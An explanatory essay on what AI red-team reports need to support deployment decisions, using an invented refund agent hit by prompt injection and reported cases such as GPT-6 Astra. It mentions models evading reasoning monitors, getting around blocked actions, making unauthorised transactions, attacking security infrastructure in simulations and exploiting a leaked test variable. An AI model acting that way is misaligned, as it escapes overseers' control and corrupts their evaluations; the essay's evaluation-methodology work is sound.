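# What a red-team report must contain to justify a deployment decision

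## How a red-team report feeds a deployment decision

A red team is a group of people or programs that attacks a system, with its owner's permission, to find failures before real attackers or users do. AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic use red teams to test their models before launch. The testers report what they tried and what happened. Someone with authority over the product then reads the report, usually alongside other evidence, and decides whether to release the system, release it with conditions, restrict who can use it, delay it or withhold it. A report with enough information for engineers to repair the system may not have enough for that person to make the decision.

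*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces red teaming to a war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussian forces and red pieces for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, ran simulations for the US government in which a red team played the Soviet Union. The National Security Agency applied the idea to computers in the 1980s, when independent evaluators attacked classified systems to find weaknesses to repair. In the 1990s, organisations hired "tiger teams" of specialists for work similar to today's penetration tests, in which firms pay for authorised attempts to break into their own systems. When ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, few AI researchers without a military or security background knew the term "red teaming". Less than a year later, the hacker conference DEF CON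 hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to that time.

AI red teaming has lost some of the discipline of cyber red teaming. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) draws on a review of 99 papers about AI red teams and 69 about cyber red teams. None of the AI papers mentioned a pre-engagement stage, the planning a cyber red team does before it attacks. Without a record of that planning, a reader has trouble telling which attacker the test was meant to imitate.

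### From attack attempt to sign-off

An invented example makes the steps easier to follow. Suppose a retailer wants to put a refund agent into service: a program, built on a language model, that answers customer email and can issue refunds of up to $200. A tester sends it an ordinary-looking complaint with a line buried in the text that tells the agent to pay the refund into someone else's account. This is a prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. (A jailbreak is a different trick, an input that gets a model to give help its developers trained it to refuse.)

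Each such email is one attack attempt. If the money arrives in the wrong account, the tester writes up a finding, which is a record of the failure with the evidence and conditions that another person needs to reproduce it. For the refund agent, these are the text of the email, the agent's version and settings, and the log of what it did. Five emails that all work because the agent never checks the account name count as five attempts but one finding, and an engineer may be able to stop all five with one change.

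Somebody then has to judge the severity of the finding, based on the harm it allows and the effort it takes to exploit. A $200 loss is more severe if the same email works every time and any customer could copy it from a web forum. Scoring methods are meant to make such judgements comparable, and the result determines which repairs come first.

After the repair, the red team attacks again. Majumdar and colleagues want organisations to check as well that the repair has not introduced new problems. They call red teaming merely performative if it lacks this loop of tracking, ranking, repairing and checking. Repairs to AI systems, though, are often incomplete. Sinha and colleagues point out that many of the best-known weaknesses of AI systems have no known fix, whereas a small code change often fixes an ordinary software flaw. They recommend layers of defence that make attacks harder. The retailer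 probably cannot make the language model immune to hidden instructions, but it can have a clerk approve any payment to a new account. Such a measure is a safeguard, a term that also covers refusal training, limits on access, monitoring, and classifiers (programs that screen what goes into a model or comes out of it).

The residual risk is the risk that remains after repairs and safeguards. The sign-off authority, the person or body entitled to accept that risk, either accepts or refuses it. Accepting it is normal, since no organisation needs to remove every risk its red team identifies. But whoever accepts the risk should know what it consists of, including the part that nobody has examined.

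Even skilled red teaming can fail to inform a deployment decision for organizational reasons. *Organization Matters* (2025), a qualitative study of red teaming for generative AI, found that companies often treat the exercise as "the last pass" before launch. By then the design is settled, and people resist findings that question it because they mean expensive rework and a late product. One participant described a weather-prediction software project in which the team got in through a backdoor and paused the sensors linked to the AI system. A flaw like that is hard to repair just before launch. A report that lists only what the engineers could repair in time will omit such flaws, which are the findings the sign-off authority most needs.

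### Finding flaws and supporting a claim of safety

A team looking for flaws does well when it finds serious ones quickly and describes them clearly. It can follow hunches, drop an unproductive line of attack after an hour and spend a week on a promising one. Developers can fix the flaws it finds without knowing how many attempts failed.

When a developer offers the same report as evidence that a system is safe enough, the failed attempts start to matter, as does any evidence about whether a real attacker would have done better. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) shows what such an argument would require for an AI assistant that could help a novice cause large-scale harm. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a given setting. In the paper's example, the red team tries to get answers to a prepared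 set of harmful requests despite the safeguards, and the developer plots the number of requests fulfilled against the hours each tester spent. The developer then combines these results with estimates of how much time real wrongdoers would be willing to spend, in a model that estimates the expected harm the assistant adds. If the estimate exceeds a set threshold, the developer does not deploy.

The conversion works only under certain assumptions, each of which the developer has to defend. The prepared requests must resemble those that real attackers would make, and the safeguards in the test must be no stronger than those in use. The testers must be more competent, on average, than the novices they stand in for, with comparable resources and a good incentive to succeed. If they were half-hearted, a reassuring curve reflects their lack of effort more than the strength of the safeguards. The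 model must also behave in the test as it will after launch.

If the refund agent's testers reported only ten reproducible flaws, the engineers could start fixing them right away, but the manager who has to approve the launch would have little basis for a decision. The report would lack a coverage claim, which states how much of what could go wrong the testers examined. The manager also couldn't tell whether the testers stopped because they ran out of ideas or because their contract ended, and so couldn't judge whether an eleventh flaw was likely.

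Better test design narrows this gap but doesn't close it. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends keeping the red team separate from the people who build the safeguards, so that the two groups don't share blind spots, and giving the team extra advantages because a real attacker might put in much more effort. It also says that current red teaming can measure how hard a dangerous capability is to reach, but that relating this difficulty to overall risk needs more research. Automation has further blurred the two purposes, because programs can now make attack attempts in bulk and return a percentage that looks like a measurement of safety. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) examines when such percentages should count as measurements.

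### The decisions and the evidence each one needs

The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets out most of the available decisions. It is a voluntary way for developers of the most capable general-purpose models to comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories go ahead only if they judge the risks acceptable. Otherwise they must, as necessary, keep the model off the market, restrict it, withdraw it or recall it, then add safeguards and assess the risks again. In a statement in the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the text, *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who chaired the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. The retailer with the refund agent would not be one of them, but it has the same options.

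An unrestricted release requires the most evidence because it exposes the system to everyone. The report must cover the complete product, the full range of likely attackers and the failures that remain. The Code also requires a safety margin in case testers missed some of the model's capabilities or attackers get around the safeguards.

A release with conditions needs evidence that the conditions work. If the retailer decides that a clerk must approve each refund above $50, the team has to attack the agent with that clerk in place, on a busy day, and see whether he reads what he approves. Evidence about a model can easily fail to show whether the conditions work, as OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 illustrates. The conditions included classifiers, stricter refusals for accounts that OpenAI considers higher-risk, and a monitor that stops possibly unauthorised actions. Two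 days before launch, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. It also reported that Astra never attacked surrounding security infrastructure in simulated tests where Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to do so 56% of the time. Both results are good evidence about the model's own behaviour, but they don't show how much the classifiers and the monitor add.

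If a developer plans to restrict access to a model, the evidence has to show how useful the model's capability is to attackers and to defenders, and how the developer will choose its users and keep others out. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to a small number of partners, for defensive security work, after finding that the model could discover and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers on its own. In the model's system card, Anthropic rated catastrophic risk as low and stated that its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, did not require the restriction. It restricted access because the capability would help attackers as well as defenders. Restricted access suits the refund agent poorly, because anyone can send an email.

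An unresolved doubt about a model's capabilities is enough to justify a delay. On August 7, 2026, after a few days of evaluations, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. That level is a capability threshold, a predefined degree of dangerous ability at which a developer's rules require stronger safeguards. OpenAI held back parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened and tested its protections, and by September 1 it had concluded that Astra did meet the threshold. It began a staged launch on September 3. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that a limited set of organisations would get the model first, with paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers to follow within days.

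A decision to withhold a system altogether can rest on very little testing. Twenty attempts may be enough if they produce one severe finding that others can reproduce, and repairs keep failing on retest. Release requires more evidence because the sign-off authority also has to be satisfied about failures the team did not find.

### Three documents

The term "red-team report" usually covers three documents. The testers write the first, which contains the attack texts, the logs and the steps for reproducing each failure. Much of this is unsafe to publish because a reader could use it as instructions.

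The second is the internal decision file, which combines the red team's results with other evidence and argues for a course of action. Under OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff prepare a Capabilities Report on whether a model has crossed a threshold and a Safeguards Report on how well its protections work. An internal advisory group reads both, assesses the remaining risk and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides. OpenAI was rewriting this framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The EU Code asks developers to send a similar file to the EU's AI Office. It must contain a detailed justification for accepting the risks, the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail, and an account of how the company reached its decision. The developer also supplies at least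 five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that officials can interpret the results themselves. It includes any available reports from outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows.

A developer publishes a system card with a model to report the model's safety tests and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives jailbreak and prompt-injection results and notes that the jailbreak tests ran without the safeguards used in production. *Safety overview* (2026) summarizes the card in seven points. Most describe improvements, but one acknowledges that, under adversarial testing, Astra could sometimes evade the monitors that read its reasoning. Six days after publication, OpenAI expanded the card's account of its alignment tests, adding that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. A sign-off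 authority needs that caution before launch, but the public cannot tell from the card whether the decision file already contained it. Likewise, information missing from a system card may still have been in the evidence that the company's leadership saw.

### The refund agent's test results

At the invented retailer, four testers spent a total of 480 hours attacking the refund agent. They made 300 attempts at each of three goals.

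| Attacker's goal | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Divert a refund to another account | 300 | 12 |
| Disclose another customer's details | 300 | 28 |
| Export the customer database | 300 | 0 |

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal under stated conditions. Here it is 4% for diverting refunds, about 9% for disclosing details and zero for stealing the database. The attacker budget is the number of attempts, hours or amount of computing power an attacker is assumed to have. Here it was 300 attempts per goal, averaging 32 minutes each. The twelve diverted refunds could have cost the retailer at most $2,400. The possible loss from the 28 disclosures has no such limit, and a stolen database would be worse than both.

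The manager who must approve the launch has these figures and a launch date in two weeks. She wants to conclude that the refund problem is small, the disclosure problem needs a repair, and the database is safe. She needs to know which of these conclusions the figures support, and what else the testers must tell her before she can draw them.

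## Describing the test so that others can judge it

The manager at the invented retailer knows that 12 of 300 attempts diverted a refund. She doesn't know whether the testers attacked the version that will go live, whether they could read the agent's instructions, or who decided what counted as a success. Depending on the answers, the 4% success rate may reflect the risk at launch, or it may describe a system that customers will never use. Penetration testers have had to answer such questions for clients for decades, so their reports are a good place to start.

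### What penetration testers report

The US standards agency NIST's technical guide to security testing, SP 800-115 (2008), includes a template for rules of engagement, which the client and the testers agree on before the first attack. The rules cover which systems the testers may touch, which techniques they may use and when, whom they must call if something breaks, and how they must handle any data they obtain. Sinha and colleagues found this planning missing from the AI papers they reviewed.

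The Penetration Testing Execution Standard, written by a group of security practitioners, starts with the same negotiations and ends with a two-part report. The first part is a short account for executives of how exposed the organisation is and what it should do about it. The second part, for engineers, covers the scope, the route the testers took, the evidence for each weakness and the proposed fix.

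The PCI Security Standards Council's *Penetration Testing Guidance* (2015) is for companies that handle card payments. It outlines a report with a summary, separate statements of scope, method and limitations, a narrative of the testing, the findings and the tools used. Each finding includes a severity rating and the systems affected. The guidance also covers retests and how long to keep the evidence. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes free guidance on software security, recommends in its Web Security Testing Guide that testers list anything that limited their work, such as areas they were not allowed to test, broken functions, missing credentials or too little time, and that they warn readers that the results describe the system at one point in time.

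Exclusions can change the meaning of a finding. Suppose the invented retailer forbids its testers to move real money, so they count a refund as diverted once the agent orders the payment. The test then doesn't show whether the bank's own checks would have stopped it. This is a reasonable way to run the test, but the manager needs to see the limitation in her summary. If it appears only in the engineers' part, she may assume that an untested area is safe. Dates matter too, because if the testers finished on the 10th and a colleague rewrote the agent's instructions on the 12th, the report describes an earlier version of the agent.

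### What an AI test adds

A language model may ignore a malicious email 24 times and act on the same email the 25th time, whereas a flaw in conventional software that can be exploited today can normally be exploited tomorrow. The model's behaviour also depends on its instructions, its tools and the screening around it. The developer can change all of these without changing the model's name, so the name does not identify what was tested in the way a version number usually does for conventional software.

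*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting such details, written after consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. It applies to benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions) that measure a model's chemical and biological capabilities. Its 28 criteria fall into six groups: the threat the test relates to, how the testers built and graded it, how they got the model to perform, the results, the human or other baseline for comparison, and the interpretation. For most criteria, a developer earns half a point for meeting a minimum version and a full point for meeting a fuller one.

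STREAM requires a developer to state exactly which version of the model it tested and whether that version is the one it released. If it isn't, the developer should estimate how much the two versions differ in capability. A product name isn't enough to identify the version. In the GPT-6 Astra system card, OpenAI warns that its comparison figures for older models may come from later versions than those it first launched. The test can also change. In the main text of the card, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around a blocked action in 5% of runs, but the figure is 7.3% in an appendix that OpenAI added less than three weeks later, after slightly updating the test. Someone who compared a new model's score with the wrong figure would misjudge the improvement.

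The instructions a developer gives a model, known as the system prompt, can matter as much as the choice of model. OpenAI tested its models in simulated workplaces with and without a policy that tells an agent when to stop and ask the user for approval. Sol, the old model, made unauthorised transactions 38.0% of the time without the policy and 7.4% with it. Astra, the new model, made them 6.8% of the time without the policy, so adding the policy reduced this kind of failure about as much as switching models. A report on the invented refund agent that left out the system prompt would therefore be missing one of the main causes of the agent's results.

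The report should describe the test environment with the same care. If the copy of the refund agent that the testers attacked had no working connection to the customer database, the manager would learn nothing from their 300 failed attempts to export it. OpenAI ran into a milder version of this problem when it set Astra to find and exploit unknown flaws in a widely used web browser. Astra succeeded after 29 hours, but the supervising experts then found that the build it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the official release. They told Astra to adapt its attack to that release, which took another 12 hours. If OpenAI had not described both builds, readers could not tell that only the second result supports a conclusion about the browser people actually use.

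Whether to test with safeguards is a harder choice. With the safeguards off, testers learn what an attacker could get from the model after defeating them, and with the safeguards on, they learn how hard the safeguards are to defeat. McCaslin and colleagues recommend doing both, and reporting whether anyone tried to get past the safeguards and how much effort they spent, for example in hours. Testers also can't assume that the version without safeguards is always more capable. McCaslin and colleagues point out that in two of OpenAI's tests of its earlier model o1, the version with safeguards scored higher, possibly because training a model not to refuse also makes it slightly worse at the task.

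Even "with production safeguards" can be too vague, because a product's safeguards may differ between the ways to access it. OpenAI runs a monitor that looks for signs of Astra acting outside its instructions, but not in the Chat Completions API, one of its interfaces for software developers. In another, the Responses API, the monitor checks requests that carry no persistent record of the conversation, but it can't link them or automatically pause the conversation. A red team that attacked only through ChatGPT would have tested different defences from those that some paying customers get.

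The report should also describe the testers' access, time and instructions. OpenAI gave outside red teams a special interface that showed which stage of the safeguards had blocked an attack. Its own testers could read the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies. Ordinary attackers have neither advantage, so a failed attack by these testers is stronger evidence that the safeguards work than the same failure by someone without that access. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, had much less time. It tested a near-final version of Astra for three days and could see the model's reasoning on two of them. It concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it observed were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment, partly because the time was so short and partly because the model so often generated statements that it was being tested. Testers' instructions also affect what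 they find, which makes the coverage claim harder to support.

A report needs to give a unit for its number of attempts. OpenAI estimates that one measured part of its automated red teaming used 200,000 GPU-hours, counted in units of a standard chip. That estimate covers only the computing used by the model under attack, not by the attacking models, so a reader can't compare it directly with another developer's total.

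Finally, the report should explain how attempts were graded. If people did the grading, McCaslin and colleagues ask for their qualifications, the instructions they followed and how often they agreed. If a model did it, they ask which model and whether anyone checked its grades against human ones, since automated graders can favour models from their own family. The rule for awarding credit also affects the results. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, describe a virology test in which OpenAI's o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% when they had to pick one correct answer from a list. When the test's designers, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, required every correct answer and no wrong ones, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, an improvement that the easier format had hidden.

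For the invented refund agent, the testers can put most of this on half a page:

| Detail | Entry in the invented report |
|---|---|
| Model | Dated version, the same one the retailer plans to launch |
| System prompt | Launch wording, with the full text in an annex |
| Tools and data | Order lookup, refunds of up to $200, and a working connection to a database of fictional customers |
| Safeguards | No clerk approval and no email filter |
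| Testers | Four people, two of whom had attacked AI agents before |
| Access | Could read the system prompt and the agent's logs |
| Effort | 300 attempts at each goal, 480 hours in all |
| Success, refunds | The agent orders a payment to an account that isn't the customer's |
| Success, data | Another customer's details, or the whole database, reach the tester |

The manager can now see that the 4% was measured on an agent working without a clerk, against attackers who had read its instructions. Customers will have to deal with the clerk and won't see the instructions, so the figure may well overstate the danger after launch. She shouldn't lower it on her own, though, because nobody has yet measured how much the clerk helps.

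### Missing details and unexplained omissions

Developers' reports often lack such details. Reed and colleagues checked three reports from spring 2025 against STREAM, covering OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports for being among the most detailed available. Two analysts judged most of the tests independently, then settled their disagreements with the third author and sent the results to the companies for comment. There were seven criteria that no report met. None of the reports gave an example question, a full account of how the testers got the best performance out of the model, or a concrete result that would have proved the developer's conclusion wrong.

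Many of the other gaps look easy to close, since one company had often supplied what another left out. Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals for its version of the virology test but no scores for human experts, while the other two companies gave expert scores but no intervals. For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic reported results on a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons. Reed and colleagues couldn't tell from Anthropic's description whether the questions asked for facts that a model could recall or for plans it had to reason out. A sample question with the dangerous parts blacked out would have helped.

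A red team can't adopt STREAM unchanged. McCaslin and colleagues warn that the standard is not sufficient for red teaming and that some criteria may not fit. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) likewise covers only automated evaluations. STREAM's criteria on versions, safeguards and grading transfer to red teaming with little change, but those on question sets don't, because a red team invents its attacks as it goes along and has to explain how it chose them. STREAM also judges only the reporting, so a developer could get full marks for describing a bad test perfectly. McCaslin and colleagues say outright that nobody should use the score to decide whether a model is safe. A high score does mean that the sign-off authority has enough information to notice that the test was bad.

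*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) covers a different case, in which a company's own staff use a model before the public does. California and New York have laws that cover risks from such use, and the EU's Code of Practice arguably does too, but all three leave companies much freedom over what to report. The April 2026 proposal specifies what the reports should contain. A developer would argue that the model is safe to use internally by considering two dangers, a model that misbehaves on its own and an employee who abuses it. For each, the report would cover means, motive and opportunity. A developer would have 14 days to submit a new argument if the earlier one no longer held, and would report every three months in any case.

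Delaney and colleagues' rule on omissions is the most useful part of their guide for red teams. If a company leaves out a type of evidence that the guide lists, it should explain why that evidence would be uninformative in its case. Otherwise a reader can't tell a deliberate omission from a gap in the assessment. They give the example of METR, an independent evaluator, which skipped certain sabotage tests of GPT-5 and stated that the model's limited ability to act as an agent made them unnecessary. Because METR stated its reason, other experts can dispute it.

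The rule only works if there is a list to omit things from. Delaney and colleagues provide one for internal use, but no equally accepted list exists for red-teaming a customer-service agent. The invented retailer can make its own by agreeing the scope before testing starts, as penetration testers do, and then accounting for every item. "We did not test image attachments because the agent cannot open them" is a one-line statement that an engineer can check in a minute. "We did not test image attachments because we ran out of time" is just as acceptable in a report, but the manager should weigh it very differently. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, recommends that evaluators state the purpose of the test and the uses it is meant to inform, which is a sensible starting point for any such list.

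The proposal also asks developers to present the strongest counterarguments to their own conclusions, and to put prompts, scoring criteria and other technical details in an annex so that others can repeat the work. Developers will probably resist including the counterarguments more than the annex, especially if their lawyers expect a regulator to read the document. The counterarguments are also what a sign-off authority is least likely to think of without help.

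### Three test conditions in the Astra system card

SecureBio tested Astra in several configurations, and readers need to keep these apart to make sense of the results. According to OpenAI, SecureBio had a pre-release version for measuring capabilities, a "helpful-only" version without the usual biological restrictions, and two versions with safeguards. OpenAI switched off its production classifiers for the capability tests. The pre-release version scored 57.8% on SecureBio's virology test, the highest result SecureBio had seen. This score is evidence of what the model knows, but an ordinary user would not have the same access to that knowledge. In a separate test of the safeguards, a protected version refused 82.9% of the requests it was supposed to refuse and allowed 95.3% of the harmless ones. The 82.9% applies only to that version and includes "soft" refusals, in which the model replies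 without really answering.

Refusals also complicate the capability scores. SecureBio left refused questions out of its calculation. In its own tests, OpenAI counts them as correct to get a cautious upper estimate. On one set of 60 questions about practical laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63.33% before this adjustment and 90.00% after it. OpenAI's warning level for that test was 80%, so the model exceeded it only because refusals were counted as correct. OpenAI reported both scores, so readers can see the effect of the adjustment.

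The second case is a mistake that OpenAI corrected on September 22, 2026, 19 days after releasing Astra. It replaced the model's scores on HealthBench, a test of health advice, because it had misconfigured the earlier runs. The corrected score on the version for clinicians is 64.7, against 60.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The card doesn't give the old scores or say what was misconfigured, so readers can't tell whether the mistake had raised the scores or by how much. HealthBench measures performance, so it probably had little bearing on the decision to launch. If the figure for diverted refunds had to be corrected in the same way, the manager at the invented retailer would need the old number, the new one, the cause, and a statement of whether her approval still stands.

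The third problem was a leak in the test. OpenAI gave models groups of five candidate proteins and asked which would bind to a target. Exactly one in each group did, but the test wasn't supposed to reveal that. Some interim versions of Astra inferred it from a variable name in the test environment that included "single_true". With that hint, a model without any knowledge of proteins can pick one candidate at random and be right 20% of the time, compared with the 30% that OpenAI had used as its warning level. The leak can't have inflated the released model's result, since Astra scored zero. But it undermines the test as a measure of biological skill, and it contributed to OpenAI's decision to retire the test.

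OpenAI found the leak by analysing the models' transcripts, and the score alone would not have revealed it. Red teams can make similar mistakes. For example, if every fictional customer in the refund agent's database had a name beginning with "TEST", the agent might treat their emails with unusual suspicion, and the measured attack success rate would be too low. A report should therefore state whether anyone read the logs, how many they read, and whether these included failed attacks as well as successful ones.

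### Keeping details from attackers

A complete report is also useful to criminals. This risk is greater for AI systems because many of their weaknesses have no known fix, so an attack published today may still work next year. Delaney and colleagues note that penetration-test reports are rarely made public for much the same reason. They add that a misbehaving AI system might get access to a report on how its developer monitors it.

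Their answer is to write more than one version. The regulator receives as complete a report as is reasonably possible, and the public gets a summary from which the company may remove trade secrets and anything dangerous. Details of how the company guards against its own employees go to the regulator in a separate confidential annex. Similarly, the account of safeguards in OpenAI's system card for Astra is a public summary of the internal Safeguards Report. OpenAI also withheld the name of the browser that Astra broke into and the details of the exploit, but reported how long the attack took.

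There is less agreement about which details to publish. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025), which covers safety tests in biology, sets out three levels of disclosure. The models tested, sample tasks, main findings and limitations can be public. In-depth evaluation methods and fully specified threat models are shared only with trusted networks, and specific vulnerabilities stay private. McCaslin and colleagues would instead have developers publish their methods unless a particular detail is sensitive. In that case, the developer would give the detail to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and include a statement from that body in the report. Their sample redacted question hides the pathogen and the procedure but shows that the answer includes a four-step protocol of about 600 words, so a reader can still judge how demanding the task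 is.

The second approach suits red-team reports better, because most of the details in this section are of little use to an attacker. Knowing that four people spent 480 hours on the invented refund agent, or that the clerk was absent, would not help anyone break into it, but the text of the twelve emails that worked could. If a report withheld all these details for security reasons, readers could not tell a weak test from a strong one.

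Statements from outside bodies also have a weakness, because the public has to trust an organisation that may depend on the developer for access to the next model. It helps if the organisation publishes independently of the developer, as SecureBio has done with its reports on models it tested before launch, including GPT-5.5. The manager at the invented retailer is still entitled to the unredacted report. If the payment company asks for evidence before it connects the agent to its systems, she can send the test conditions and the counts without the emails.

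## Scoring the severity of a finding

The testers at the invented retailer have two findings to rank: a prompt injection that diverts refunds and a weakness that discloses other customers' details. The engineers want to know which to repair first, and the manager wants to know whether either should stop the launch. Security specialists' established ways of rating severity measure different things. CVSS scores a flaw's technical severity, while SSVC leads to a recommended action. The attack-potential table of the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying security products, measures how much effort an attack takes.

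### CVSS 4.0

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System, or CVSS, is the usual scale for software flaws. FIRST, an international association of security response teams, maintains it and published version 4.0 in November 2023. The system has four groups of metrics. The base metrics describe how an attacker reaches the flaw and what damage follows. The single threat metric records whether attackers have a working exploit or are already using one. An organisation uses the environmental metrics to adjust the rating to its own circumstances, for example because it depends more than most on keeping certain data secret. The supplemental metrics, such as whether an attacker could automate the attack, add information without changing the score.

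For the invented refund agent, a rater might fill in the 11 base metrics for the diverted refunds like this:

| Base metric | Value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Network | The attacker only has to send an email |
| Attack complexity | Low | There is no defence to get around |
| Attack requirements | None | The attack needs no unusual set-up |
| Privileges required | None | Anyone can write to the agent |
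| User interaction | None | The agent reads its mail unaided |
| Confidentiality | None | The attacker learns nothing |
| Integrity | Low | The attacker redirects payments of up to $200 |
| Availability | None | The agent keeps working |
| Same three impacts on other systems | None | The damage stays within the refund tool |

The rater writes these values as a string of abbreviations called a vector, which starts AV:N/AC:L for a network attack of low complexity. A calculator then tests the vector for six things: how easily an attacker reaches the flaw, how complicated the attack is, how much it damages the system, how much it damages other systems, how mature the exploit is, and whether the worst damage hits what the organisation most needs to protect. The results put the vector into one of 270 groups, each with its own score. FIRST's working group set these scores by asking experts to compare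 typical vectors from different groups, turning the comparisons into a ranking, and fitting the ranking to a scale from 0 to 10. The calculator may then subtract a little if the vector is less severe than the worst one in its group.

The refund diversion scores 6.9, the top of the medium band (4.0 to 6.9). Scores from 7.0 are high and those from 9.0 are critical. Another rater could easily get a different score. The CVSS metric "attack requirements" has a value for attacks that may need several tries for reasons outside the attacker's control. An email that works 4% of the time arguably fits, and using that value lowers the score to 6.3. A rater who instead considers redirecting a customer's money a serious loss of integrity would enter "high" for integrity and get 8.7.

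The disclosure finding also scores 6.9 if the rater considers the loss of confidentiality low. The manager then sees the same score for a loss of at most $200 per email and a loss with no obvious limit.

Before a launch, the threat metric can make medium findings look minor. If a rater leaves it blank, the score assumes the worst case, in which attackers already use the flaw. The refund diversion would score 5.5 if someone had published a working exploit but nobody had used it. Since only the red team knows about it, the strictly correct value is "unreported", which lowers the score to 2.7, a low rating. Nearly every pre-launch finding is unreported because outsiders haven't had access to the system, and that reason disappears once customers start writing to the agent. The base score is therefore better before launch, and the report should specify which score it gives.

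### SSVC

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) produces an action instead of a score. The Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University developed it with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). A rater follows a decision tree, answering one question at each branch. In CISA's version, the questions are whether anyone is exploiting the flaw, whether an attacker could automate the attack, whether the attacker gains partial or total control, and how much the organisation's essential work and the public's well-being would suffer. The tree ends in one of four outcomes. "Track" means repairing the flaw in the normal update cycle, and "Track*" means doing the same while watching the flaw more closely. "Attend" means involving supervisors and repairing the flaw sooner, and "Act" means involving the leadership and repairing it as soon as possible.

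Nobody outside the red team is exploiting the flaw that diverts refunds. A script could send thousands of emails, so the attack can be automated. The attacker gains partial control, and the effect on the retailer's essential work is low or medium, so the outcome is "Track". If criminals start using the attack, the outcome becomes "Attend".

CISA built this tree for flaws in software that organisations already run, so "Track" doesn't mean the agent is safe to launch. But SSVC encourages organisations to write their own trees. The invented retailer could ask whether an outsider can trigger the failure, whether it affects another customer's money or data, and whether a safeguard has stopped it in a test. The outcomes could be launch, launch with a clerk, and hold. The manager could see which answer led to "hold" and challenge it, which is harder to do with a score of 6.9. However, a tree with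 three outcomes puts many findings into the same one, so the engineers would still need another way to order their repairs.

### The Common Criteria attack-potential table

Evaluators who certify products under the Common Criteria estimate how capable an attacker has to be by adding up points for five factors, using a table in the 2022 edition of the scheme's evaluation methodology. Time ranges from 0 points for a day or less to 19 for more than six months. Expertise ranges from 0 for a layman to 8 for several experts in different fields, and knowledge of the product from 0 for public information to 11 for its most closely held secrets. Opportunity ranges from 0 for unlimited access to 10 for difficult access, and equipment from 0 to 9. A high total means a difficult attack, so the scale runs in the opposite direction to CVSS.

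Here is the calculation for the invented refund diversion:

| Factor | Level | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to one week | 1 |
| Expertise | Proficient | 3 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public | 0 |
| Opportunity | Easy | 1 |
| Equipment | Standard | 0 |
| Total | | 5 |

Any total below 10 falls in the lowest band, "Basic". An attacker with very modest means could carry out this attack, and a certified product with such a flaw would not resist even the weakest class of attacker in the scheme. The week is the time an attacker would need to find and use one working email, so it doesn't conflict with the 480 hours the team spent on all three goals.

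The entry for knowledge needs checking, though. The testers could read the agent's system prompt, which customers can't. If their twelve successful emails depended on the prompt's wording, an attacker would need information that the retailer keeps within one team. Such information counts as "sensitive" in the table and scores 7 points, which raises the total to 12 and moves the attack up a band, to "Enhanced-Basic". The testers could find out in an afternoon by having someone who has never seen the prompt try to write an email that works.

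Language models make the expertise entry less certain too. A layman who asks a capable model to write the malicious email may do as well as a proficient attacker, and the total would then be 2. The table measures only effort, so a report that uses it has to state the harm separately. If the same email could export the customer database, the attack would still get 5 points.

### How far to trust the scores

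The best-known criticism of the CVSS formula is *Towards Improving CVSS* (2018), by Jonathan Spring and colleagues at the Software Engineering Institute, which developed SSVC. The paper objected that the formula did arithmetic on categories. In version 3, a high loss of confidentiality had a weight of 0.56 and a low one 0.22, and the formula combined these with the weights for other metrics. But a rater who picks "high" has judged only that the loss is worse than a low one, not that it is about two and a half times as bad. The paper found no adequate justification for the formula and objected that organisations treated a score for technical severity as a measure of risk.

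The critics had an alternative to promote, but their objection holds regardless. CVSS version 4.0 partly addresses it, because the scores now come from comparisons that experts made. But the scores still only rank flaws, so a flaw that scores 8 ranks above one that scores 4 but could be twice as bad or fifty times as bad.

Raters also disagree about which category to pick. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2024), Julia Wunder and colleagues had 196 CVSS users rate common types of software flaw in an online survey. The participants disagreed on particular metrics even for the top three types on a well-known list of dangerous weaknesses. When 59 participants rated the same flaws again in a follow-up survey, 68% gave different severity ratings. Most participants knew that CVSS had problems but still found it useful.

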